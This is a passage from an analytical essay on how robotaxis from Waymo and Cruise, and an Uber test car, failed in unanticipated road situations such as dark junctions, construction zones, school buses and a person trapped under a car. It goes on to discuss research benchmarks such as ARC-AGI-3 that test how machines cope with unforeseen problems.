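A made-up example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 70 assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 210 requests a minute, which is plenty when the cars' problems are unrelated. But if 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits nearly five minutes. By then, the first cars have reached the next dark junction and sent new requests.

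The outage involved only foreseeable problems. Waymo had a plan for dark traffic lights, which it says had worked in smaller outages. The plan was adequate for one car but not for a whole fleet using it at once, a problem engineers could easily miss when testing one car at a time.

Waymo responded by updating its software to alert the cars to power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Brooks objects that this solves a staffing problem by removing a safety check. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the check was usually unnecessary, though they don't show how many of the cars had requested help first.

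An update like this reaches every car, whereas a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But the update still comes after the event that prompted it.

### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can block a junction for an hour without adding to its crash record. Brooks reports that traffic jammed across the north of San Francisco for several hours on 4 July 2026, as crowds gathered for the fireworks, and he blames Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recalls that the authorities had earlier ordered robotaxis off the streets, partly because the cars caused traffic jams and got in the way of emergency crews. Crash figures leave out the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late, as well as illegal passes of school buses in which the car hits no one.

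Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some crashes. Waymo counts a crash if another driver runs into its stopped car, but not if that driver swerves around the car and hits a cyclist, because nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. This is reasonable, since police records don't count untouched vehicles either. But Waymo's cars stop when they have no better plan, so the comparison may omit more of the harm they cause than of the harm human drivers cause.

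The average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Judging by Waymo's own logs, about one mile in 3,100 is unusual. Suppose its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary miles but a hundred times as many on unusual ones. If people crash equally often on both kinds of mile, the overall reduction falls from 82% to 79%, a change that a regulator looking at the total would hardly notice.

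About 87,500 of the fleet's 271 million miles would have been unusual. Even if all 183 injury crashes had happened on those miles, 99.8% of the unusual miles would have been free of injury crashes. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because people driving the same distance at their average rate would have had about a third of one injury crash. The totals therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars handle strange situations better or worse than people do, which would require comparing the two on unusual miles alone.

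Jonathan Adkins, head of the US association of state highway safety offices, argues in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about judging whether the cars reduce injuries. A passenger is better off in a car that rarely crashes, even if it sometimes freezes at a dark traffic light. The video is more useful to an engineer, because it shows a situation where the plans didn't work.

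### Brooks's forecast

In 2017 Brooks predicted that odd situations would delay driverless cars for much longer than the industry expected. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* takes its examples from Cambridgeport, his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle can block a narrow one-way street. Whether to sound the horn depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A gentle toot will move a driver who is texting, and a plumber's van may need a loud one. Sounding the horn won't hurry a delivery driver who is waiting for a signature, and it would be cruel to hoot at someone helping a frail person out of a car.

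On another day Brooks reached the end of his own one-way street and found the only road out closed for construction. His only legal option was to stop, so he broke the law and drove the wrong way. He wondered whether "hordes of empty cars" would pile up at such a junction. Empty cars did pile up in San Francisco eight years later, but the cause was a power cut.

Brooks was also right that it would take a long time. Many people in 2017 expected driverless cars to be well established by 2020. In a reply to a reader, Brooks said he expected even partial adoption to take "a decade at least". According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, a tiny share of American traffic.

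Brooks's predictions from January 2018 have mostly held up. He expected no limited driverless taxi service in a big US city before 2021, but Waymo opened one to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, slightly earlier than he predicted. He also expected no such services in ten big cities before 2025, or in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts five big cities with Waymo service in 2025 and already declares his prediction about the 50 correct. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counts 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026, with another dozen in preparation. The total would be 27, well short of 50, so Brooks will probably be right.

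Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and injure fewer people than human drivers do, though they still don't handle every edge case. Brooks was wrong to suspect that cars would need to be as intelligent as a human to do this job. A commenter he addresses as Brad came closer. "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them," Brad wrote. He predicted that companies would put every strange event into simulators, call a control centre about the rest, and keep empty cars away from roads they couldn't manage. The number of problem situations would never reach zero, but it only had to get small enough for the cars to be useful.

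Brooks did expect remote help to be part of the solution, and told another reader about hospital robots already using it. He now says that a service that depends on it isn't truly driverless, though he has agreed to count such services when scoring his predictions. The distinction matters little to passengers, but he has a point, because Waymo's software doesn't have a response for every situation and the company pays people to supply some of the missing ones. Besides remote assistants, it uses gig workers, who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a customer left open.

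One of Brooks's remaining predictions concerns a driverless taxi service on every street in Cambridgeport and New York's Greenwich Village, which he doesn't expect before 2035. Requiring every street makes this milestone harder to reach by choosing easy roads.

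## What driverless cars failed to handle

Waymo expanded into new cities throughout 2026, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. Within a week Waymo had stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere else too. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the places affected include Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

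According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), Waymo said its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on the US 101 freeway involved no collisions or injuries. These encounters therefore don't raise the fleet's crash rates, however dangerous they were for the people working there, and failures like these can be found only by looking at individual cases.

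### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

Waymo had already dealt with this problem twice in the spring. The table combines the filings for its June and November recalls.

| 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until its cars had better information about closures |
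| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Issued another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | Stopped driverless freeway trips and filed a recall on 19 November |

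NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the June recall, says the cars in the May entries into construction zones may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", The Washington Times (2026) reported. The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one.

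Rivers (2026) read the November filings and reported the autumn figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. News reports give the number of recalled vehicles as either 3,871 or 4,488. Both are right, because the June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and each of the two November recalls covered 4,488.

According to the filing, three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the update, but the DMV dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, the day before the update. These may be two events, or one event with a wrong date. The difference matters because an entry on 5 November can't show whether the update worked. The filing's date seems more reliable, since Waymo had no reason to invent a failure of its own fix.

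### What each car lacked

A car can fail because it meets an obstacle that nobody listed, doesn't recognise one that engineers did list, or recognises it but responds badly. A fallback can also cause harm. The table sorts the best-documented cases by type of failure, though some fit more than one type.

| Case | What was missing | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | Any allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Partly unlisted, and not recognised |
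| San Francisco, October 2023 | Awareness that a person was under the car | Harmful fallback |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A reason to stay stopped that outranked other rules | Wrong response |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Enough people to answer the cars' questions | Harmful fallback |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | Recognition of the closure signs | Not recognised |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | A decision to stop | Wrong response |
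| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Recognition of the closure, or the right priority for it | Not recognised, or wrong response |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Memory of an instruction | Wrong response |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Understanding of what the patrol cars were doing | Probably not recognised |

### Stopping, then driving on

Waymo's cars had a rule for school buses and usually followed it at first, but a second rule then overrode it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

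1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Another feature of the software told the car not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses.
3. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way.
4. The car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

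Both rules are sensible, and they had coexisted for some time without this result until engineers changed a third part of the system. Nobody was hurt, but police or school authorities issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November.

Such conflicts help explain why adding plans can cause new problems. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and a new rule adds another hundred. Most pairs never conflict, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and changing how the car predicts traffic may change which pairs conflict. The May construction entries may have had a similar cause, since avoiding other hazards is normally good.

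The November recall over hand signals also involved cars that stopped correctly and then moved too soon. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would assume that the instruction still applied. A universal plan could not make that assumption, because it has no memory and would treat a junction with a hidden officer like one with no officer. Waymo's software does track things over time, so the fault was presumably narrower, but the car still needed information about the recent past.

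In San Antonio, the car detected the flood and slowed down but didn't stop. According to NHTSA, the defect affects cars on higher-speed roads. The filing doesn't give a cause, but engineers may have made the cars less likely to stop in fast lanes because stopping there risks a crash from behind.

### Seen but not understood

The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance and had signs at the ramps. Waymo first responded by improving the advance information its cars had about closures. That helps only if the information is complete and up to date, so it doesn't help when a crew closes a lane without notice.

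The most serious failure of recognition happened in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 100 metres away and had more than twice the distance it needed to stop. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times. At each switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

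The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although this is common and the engineers could easily have imagined it.

Two further protections failed that night. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The safety driver, the last fallback, was looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. A better list of obstacles might have saved Herzberg, and so might a general rule to brake for anything solid that might be moving into the lane.

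On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a traffic break after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of one and was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. A person with no plan for a traffic break could handle it by being careful around a police car that was being driven oddly. The state's handbook for learner drivers describes traffic breaks, so engineers could have planned for them, but it isn't publicly known whether Waymo had.

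### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after some kinds of crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

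The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, which the company denied at the time. Cruise updated 950 cars to stay put after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Staying put can also be harmful. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's waiting cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights were out. Cruise's car did the opposite and pulled over, and either response would have been right in many other situations. A car often has to choose a fallback when it knows least about what is going on. Cruise's software had to recognise the type of crash to choose between stopping and pulling over, and it got the type wrong.

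### Few of these hazards were new

Someone had anticipated nearly everything in these cases. Construction zones have signs and cones because drivers need to notice the zones. The San Antonio car could detect floodwater, the car at the junction had at first obeyed the officer, and Waymo had plans for school buses and dark traffic lights.

The woman under the Cruise car is the best candidate for an obstacle that nobody had listed. Cruise had planned for crashes and for pedestrians, but apparently not for a pedestrian underneath the car. Even this could have been imagined, since any driver who had run somebody over would look under the car.

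Robotaxi failures mostly show that a familiar category can contain endless variety, though critics often cite them as proof that engineers can't imagine everything. "Construction zone" covers a closed ramp with a sign beside it, a row of cones next to two merging lanes, and a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago. An engineer can list "construction zones" in seconds and years later still be finding versions that the car gets wrong.

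If we count events as one kind only when the same response suits them all, some of these closures may have been new kinds of event, even though everyone knows about roadworks. That makes the list much longer, but the closures still aren't unknown unknowns. Engineers who know that a category is difficult can collect examples of it, simulate variations, or keep the cars away from it, but they can't do any of these for a hazard they have never considered.

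Human behaviour may be the most varied category. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The second question became more pressing in November because the freeway ban, which solved one problem, created a new case for the cars to handle.

### Whether another patch closes the gap

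Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days up to 6 November. Such entries should have become rare after the June update if adding plans closed the gap. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the DMV as stressing that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo may have fixed the exact situations of April and May and then met different ones, or the June software may not have worked well even on the earlier situations. The published accounts of the autumn entries don't give enough detail to tell.

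The update of 6 November had a narrower aim, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). This wording suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures more than to teach them to recognise one. Three cars then entered closed lanes on 9 November.

This is weak evidence. Eight entries in 37 days is one every four or five days. If the entries were independent and the update had changed nothing, the chance of at least one more within three days would be 1 − e^(−3 × 8/37), or about 48%. If the update had prevented nine-tenths of them, the chance would be about 6%, so another entry this soon is seven or eight times as likely if the update did nothing as if it worked very well. But the entries aren't independent, because cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same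 place. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. Three entries on one day may therefore amount to a single chance event.

The school-bus fix is also in doubt. In November 2026 the federal regulator began to examine whether the previous year's update had failed, since most of the known violations came after it. That does not show the fix failed, because the fault was active for about two months before the update, and there have been about nine months of school since. Even if the fix had cut the rate of violations by three-quarters, slightly more than half would still have come after it, and a larger share if the fleet had grown. The number of violations per car per school day would be much more useful. Some violations also have other causes, as when a remote assistant gave a car the wrong information about a bus.

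Restricting where the cars drive is the most reliable remedy in any of these cases. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Restrictions work less well for floods, because Waymo has to predict where the water will be. In both cases the car avoids the original problem, which is still unsolved when the restriction ends. Potter reports that before freeways reopen to the cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. Waymo could test the first two thoroughly, but the list of other hazards has no obvious end, so the DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

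### Routine improvement or repeated failure

A recall is a legal notice in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and says how it will fix it. In this industry, recalled cars seldom go back to a garage. Waymo, for example, owns all its cars and can update them remotely. The company told reporters that its November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". On this view, a long series of recalls shows that the company looks for problems and reports them.

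The hand-signal recall fits that description well, because Waymo had finished the update by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the notice. The school-bus recall seemed to fit too, since every car had the new software before Waymo decided to file, though the regulator is now asking whether the software worked. The flood and closed-lane recalls fit less well, because Waymo filed both before it had a final fix.

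Potter reports that Waymo also described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months. In earlier disputes, Waymo has pointed to its low crash rates. These are impressive, but they don't address the DMV's concern about construction workers, whom no car had yet hit, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

Wilkins gives the harshest assessment, writing that Waymo is "struggling to bring its self-driving cars to heel". That is a reasonable description of how the cars have handled closed freeway lanes, but it goes too far if it means they are generally out of control, since they drive millions of miles a week without such trouble.

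Hogan is more patient, and expects the cars to improve "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. He thinks there are a million more what-ifs to deal with. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth. Waymo issued four in 2026 over the cases described here, and at that rate, dealing with a million what-ifs one recall at a time would take 250,000 years. Hogan's million is a figure of speech, but the calculation shows that learning this way can work only if each fix also covers a great many cases that haven't happened yet. A person who has been caught behind a traffic break with three patrol cars doesn't need a separate lesson for one with two.

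### What the case reports leave out

None of these filings includes the number of closed lanes Waymo's cars handled correctly. If the cars passed 100 closures a day between 1 October and 6 November, eight entries would be a failure rate of about 0.2%. If they passed two a day, it would be about one in nine. Those rates would justify very different decisions, and we can't tell from the public record which is closer. We also can't tell how often human drivers mistakenly drive into the same construction zones. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school bus recall, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

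News coverage over-represents striking failures, such as the traffic break in the viral video, but companies are more likely to file recalls for problems that happen repeatedly, so recalls tend to involve familiar hazards such as school buses and roadworks. A bizarre event may happen only once, end with the car stopping safely, and never appear in a filing. The finding that most failures belong to known categories is therefore partly a result of which failures become public, though it would take a great many unreported bizarre failures to overturn it.

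The reasons for a failure can also take a long time to emerge. Federal investigators are still examining a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car struck a child near a school. Until they finish, nobody outside the company can say with much confidence which type of failure it was, or whether the car failed at all. Most of what we know about the other Waymo cases comes from the company's own filings, and the wording "and/or" in the June recall leaves the cause of seven entries unclear.

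Cruise's filing is unusual because it estimates a rate. The company calculated that before its update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only a few million driverless miles, so it might have run its cars for years without another. At the estimated rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every three to 25 weeks on average.

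## Tests that confront machines with unforeseen situations

A company testing a self-driving car may wait years for a rare event on the road, and then have little to compare the car's response with. Experimenters can find out sooner how a machine handles unforeseen situations by giving it a problem that its makers did not prepare it for.

The claim to test is that machine learning largely ignores unknown unknowns because its mathematics describes a closed world. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument with a focus on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual theory assumes that the program will meet the same range of situations in use as in training. Under that assumption, nothing unforeseen can happen, so training gives the program no incentive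 to become good at handling unforeseen situations.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of a program that learns from the size and thickness of mushrooms which ones are safe to eat. If a new species resembles the edible ones in both respects, the program is likely to classify it as safe, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar. The forager meets their definition of robustness, which requires an agent to succeed in unforeseeable situations or "at least fail gracefully".

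### Training one system or filtering many

Lehman and colleagues call the usual method *anticipate-and-train*. Engineers collect problems, add any others they can imagine, train one system until it handles them all, and release it. The alternative, *diversify-and-filter*, is to keep producing many different solutions and discard those that fail on problems that turn up later. Evolution works this way. In the late 1980s zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted the native species, although their ancestors had never lived there.

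The mussels make evolution look more reliable than it is, because we don't hear about the species that travelled in the same tanks and died. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which lasted over 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution makes life as a whole very hard to wipe out, but it doesn't do the same for a single species, let alone a single mussel. A taxi company needs each of its cars to cope, so it can't find the best design by letting cars with worse designs crash.

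Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions to everyday problems, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. The filtering could happen in simulation, but people or language models would have to write the test cases, so someone still has to anticipate the problems.

One clear advantage of a varied fleet is that its cars are less likely to all fail at once. Eleven months before the San Francisco power cut, Lehman and colleagues warned that hundreds of identical cars could meet the same rare weather and all fail on the same day.

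### A robot in a kitchen

An early experiment with household robots shows how researchers can collect examples of unforeseen situations. In *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined an ordinary planning program with GPT-3, a language model now long outdated.

1. Engineers give the planner a list of actions, with the conditions and effects of each. To serve water, the robot finds a cup, fills it at the tap and carries it to the table.
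2. Before each action, the system asks GPT-3 whether the action is suitable in the present situation, for example whether a robot should pour water into a broken cup.
3. If GPT-3 answers no, the system adds a condition to the planner's rule, such as "the cup is not broken", and plans again.
4. If no plan is left, the system asks GPT-3 about other objects in the room. If GPT-3 accepts a bowl, the planner's rules now allow the robot to serve water in a bowl.
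5. If there is still no plan, the system reports that it has no solution.

In a demonstration, a real robot was supposed to deliver a cup, but found a knife, a fork and a spoon in it and brought a bowl instead. This is much like Chapman's suggestion to deal with trouble on arrival in the case of the rowboat.

To collect possible problems, the researchers showed a plan to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site and asked them to pick a step and describe something that might go wrong with it. They got 561 usable answers for six tasks. In *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) then extended the experiment to 12 tasks and 1,085 answers from 112 people. They ran it in simulation, with a 10% chance of a problem at each action, and six volunteers judged whether the resulting plans were acceptable.

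| System | Tasks completed | Problems handled |
|---|---|---|
| Planner joined to GPT-3 | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-3 writing plans as programs with built-in checks (ProgPrompt) | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Planner with a fixed store of extra facts | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-3 planning with feedback from its surroundings (Inner Monologue) | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Planner alone | 44.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3 alone, without feedback | 10.2% | 0% |

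The planner can't handle any problems, so its 44.3% success rate is roughly its chance of not meeting one. If each action has a 10% chance of a problem, a plan with eight actions has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of meeting none. GPT-3 alone did much worse because it left out steps such as turning on the tap, or told the robot to "grab water". The combination worked best because GPT-3 supplied common sense and the planner kept the steps in a workable order.

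The system still failed to handle nearly two-thirds of the problems. It did best at setting the table, where it handled about 70%, because the problem was often a missing item and the robot could substitute another. It did badly when the power was off or the tap was dry, because the robot had no action that would help, even if the system understood the problem perfectly.

The test was also easier than a real kitchen because the researchers assumed that the robot could see what was wrong, and gave the system each problem as a fact. The Uber car in Tempe and Waymo's cars at closed lanes seem to have failed at the earlier step of recognizing what was wrong.

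When Ding and colleagues merged crowd workers' answers that meant the same thing, such as "glass is broken" and "glass is shattered", each task had only 12 to 24 different problems, or 202 in all. For serving water, most involved something broken, dirty, missing or stuck. The planner's rules didn't cover these problems, but the workers kept thinking of the same ones.

### Games without instructions

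In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, introduced a more demanding test in which the player isn't told the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. The credit for using fewer actions than people is capped. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because a player might get through the first by accident.

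The designers also needed to know whether two games were really different. A company has the same difficulty when it sorts road events into kinds. They tested whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The foundation says that people can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it. A game could therefore qualify even if most people failed, though many games had six or more successful players. The people who succeeded took about eight minutes.

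### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every game as efficiently as people do would have scored about 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives similarly low scores for the next two models. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score in September. The table adds the November scores on the standard setup, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month.

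| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Both OpenAI models got their highest scores on a setup adapted to OpenAI's software. ARC Prize explains that on the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long records so that they fit.

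Memory therefore accounts for about 30 percentage points of GPT-6.2 Astra's score. It also affects which model looks better, since Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard setup. A machine that works things out as it goes needs to remember what it has already worked out. The Waymo car that forgot a police officer's signal when something blocked its view had a much simpler version of this memory problem.

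A model could score 70.3% by completing every level with about 19% more actions than people need, or by matching people on most levels and never finishing the rest. The extra actions would hardly matter in practice, but failing to finish could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

Perhaps the early models could already reason well enough but couldn't make sense of the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes how researchers rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.4% on the official test. The comparison is imperfect because some puzzles depend on space and the official test uses harder, private games. Still, part of the difficulty was probably in interpreting the grids.

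The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 could read the grids, because its score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it extra software. But that software let the model run code to process its records of the game, which might have made up for poor spatial skills. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software. The foundation sensibly concludes that engineers can prepare a system very well for one unfamiliar game without improving its score on the next.

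### What the player does while it plays

Astra's record is good evidence that run-time planning can work. When Ginsberg argued for it in 1989, people were his only example. Astra had no stored plan for these games, yet on the adapted setup it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded where the objects were, what each control seemed to do and which moves it planned to make next, in a compact notation it invented for the game. In a separate experiment where it could also run code, it wrote its own planning programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Ding and colleagues had to write their robot's planner by hand, whereas Astra built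 one for each game.

Lehman and colleagues cited the first ARC test as support for their argument, because a task unlike anything in the training data is in effect an unknown unknown for the model. ARC results now count against that argument. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the first ARC test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third, which shows that models trained in broadly the usual way can learn some tasks that are new to them.

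It is harder to determine how new the games were to Astra. A developer could train a model on thousands of home-made games that come without instructions, so that even a game with unfamiliar rules would be a familiar kind of problem. The foundation calls this a form of overfitting, and began to suspect it after Gemini 3 used the colour code of an earlier ARC test without being told it. Lehman and colleagues make the same objection to training a program to learn how to learn. After enough practice, the program may only be working out which of its known tasks it has been given.

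The private games are meant to reduce this risk, since they are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. A score near 100% on them is unlikely to come from simple memorisation, but it could still come from practice on similar games.

### Why a designed game is still bounded

The grid has 64 × 64 cells and 16 colours, so it can show about 10⁴⁹³² pictures. No computer could list them all, but the number is finite, and the games use only a tiny fraction of them. On any turn, the player has at most 4,102 actions: five keys, undo, and a click on one of 4,096 cells. The designers could represent a game as a map of states joined by actions, and a program could explore the whole map for small levels.

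Planning is also easier in the games than on a road. Nothing changes until the player moves, so Astra could plan for as long as its budget allowed. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas the human players cost about $13 per attempt. A car in rising water has limited time to plan and usually can't undo its last action.

The games have a hidden goal, but the instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and it has good reason to expect that it can. By contrast, a driver facing a flooded road and a blocked verge doesn't know whether there is a good way out, or whether it is better to save the car or keep the road clear. ARC Prize acknowledges this limit, saying that the games have fixed, "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

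Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. That is a reasonable guess, though he made it on the day of the announcement and the game scores can't confirm it. The scores show that a machine can find unknown rules in a closed world, but they don't measure how often it would notice that something outside the rules had become relevant, such as a child's finger on the chessboard.

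Systems built for the games are even weaker evidence about open worlds. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had earlier won the midyear prize with a small language model that treats each game as a programming problem. This is a considerable achievement for software anyone can download, but its designers knew what sort of test it would face.

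### From America to Britain

Lehman and colleagues give driving abroad as an example of a surprise. In January 2025, they wrote that it would be "exceedingly ambitious" to train a car only in the United States and then use it in Britain without further training. People regularly manage to drive abroad without further training, though not very comfortably.

A successful taxi service in London wouldn't refute them if the company had first collected British data and retrained its software. It would be more informative to measure how well the unchanged American software drove on its first day, with a safety driver ready to take over, and how much local driving it needed before it did as well as at home. If a few hundred hours were enough, most of what the software had learned in America would have carried over, even if it drove badly at first.

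The comparison with people is also a little unfair. An American who hires a car at Heathrow already knows that the British drive on the left, and can read the signs and ask for advice. Engineers know it too, and could prepare the software by mirroring some of its training videos. Changing sides therefore tests how well a car adapts to an expected difference. Swindon's Magic Roundabout, which has five small roundabouts arranged around a sixth, would be a better test of the unforeseen, as long as the engineers didn't already know about it.

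### Surprises that nobody chose

An experimenter can surprise a machine and the people who built it, but can't deliberately test a situation that nobody has thought of. Every private ARC game was new to the AI companies, but someone at the foundation had invented it. Lehman and colleagues admit that it seems almost paradoxical to measure how well a system copes with what no one can anticipate.

Random testing avoids this problem to some extent. The foundation's programs made up to a million random moves in each game, partly to find crashes and faulty behaviour that more orderly tests might miss. Nobody had to imagine which sequence of moves would cause a fault. But a random player can only combine the moves on its list. Similarly, a driving simulator can combine a cyclist, a flood and a broken traffic light in a way no engineer has considered, but it can't produce a vehicle that nobody has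 programmed into it.

The other possibility is to use later events as the unforeseen situations. Lehman and colleagues suggest putting training data in the order in which it was produced and exposing competing models to whatever came next. Testers could do something similar with a car by freezing its software at the end of December and running it on recordings from the following year. The recordings would include things that nobody had imagined when the software was finished.

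Recorded drives would be a fairer test of how a car handles an open world, but a less controlled one. If the car brakes where the original driver kept going, the recording can't show what the traffic behind would have done, so testers have to simulate that part. A year's recordings may also contain only one example of a new kind of event, which isn't enough to distinguish a good response from a lucky one.
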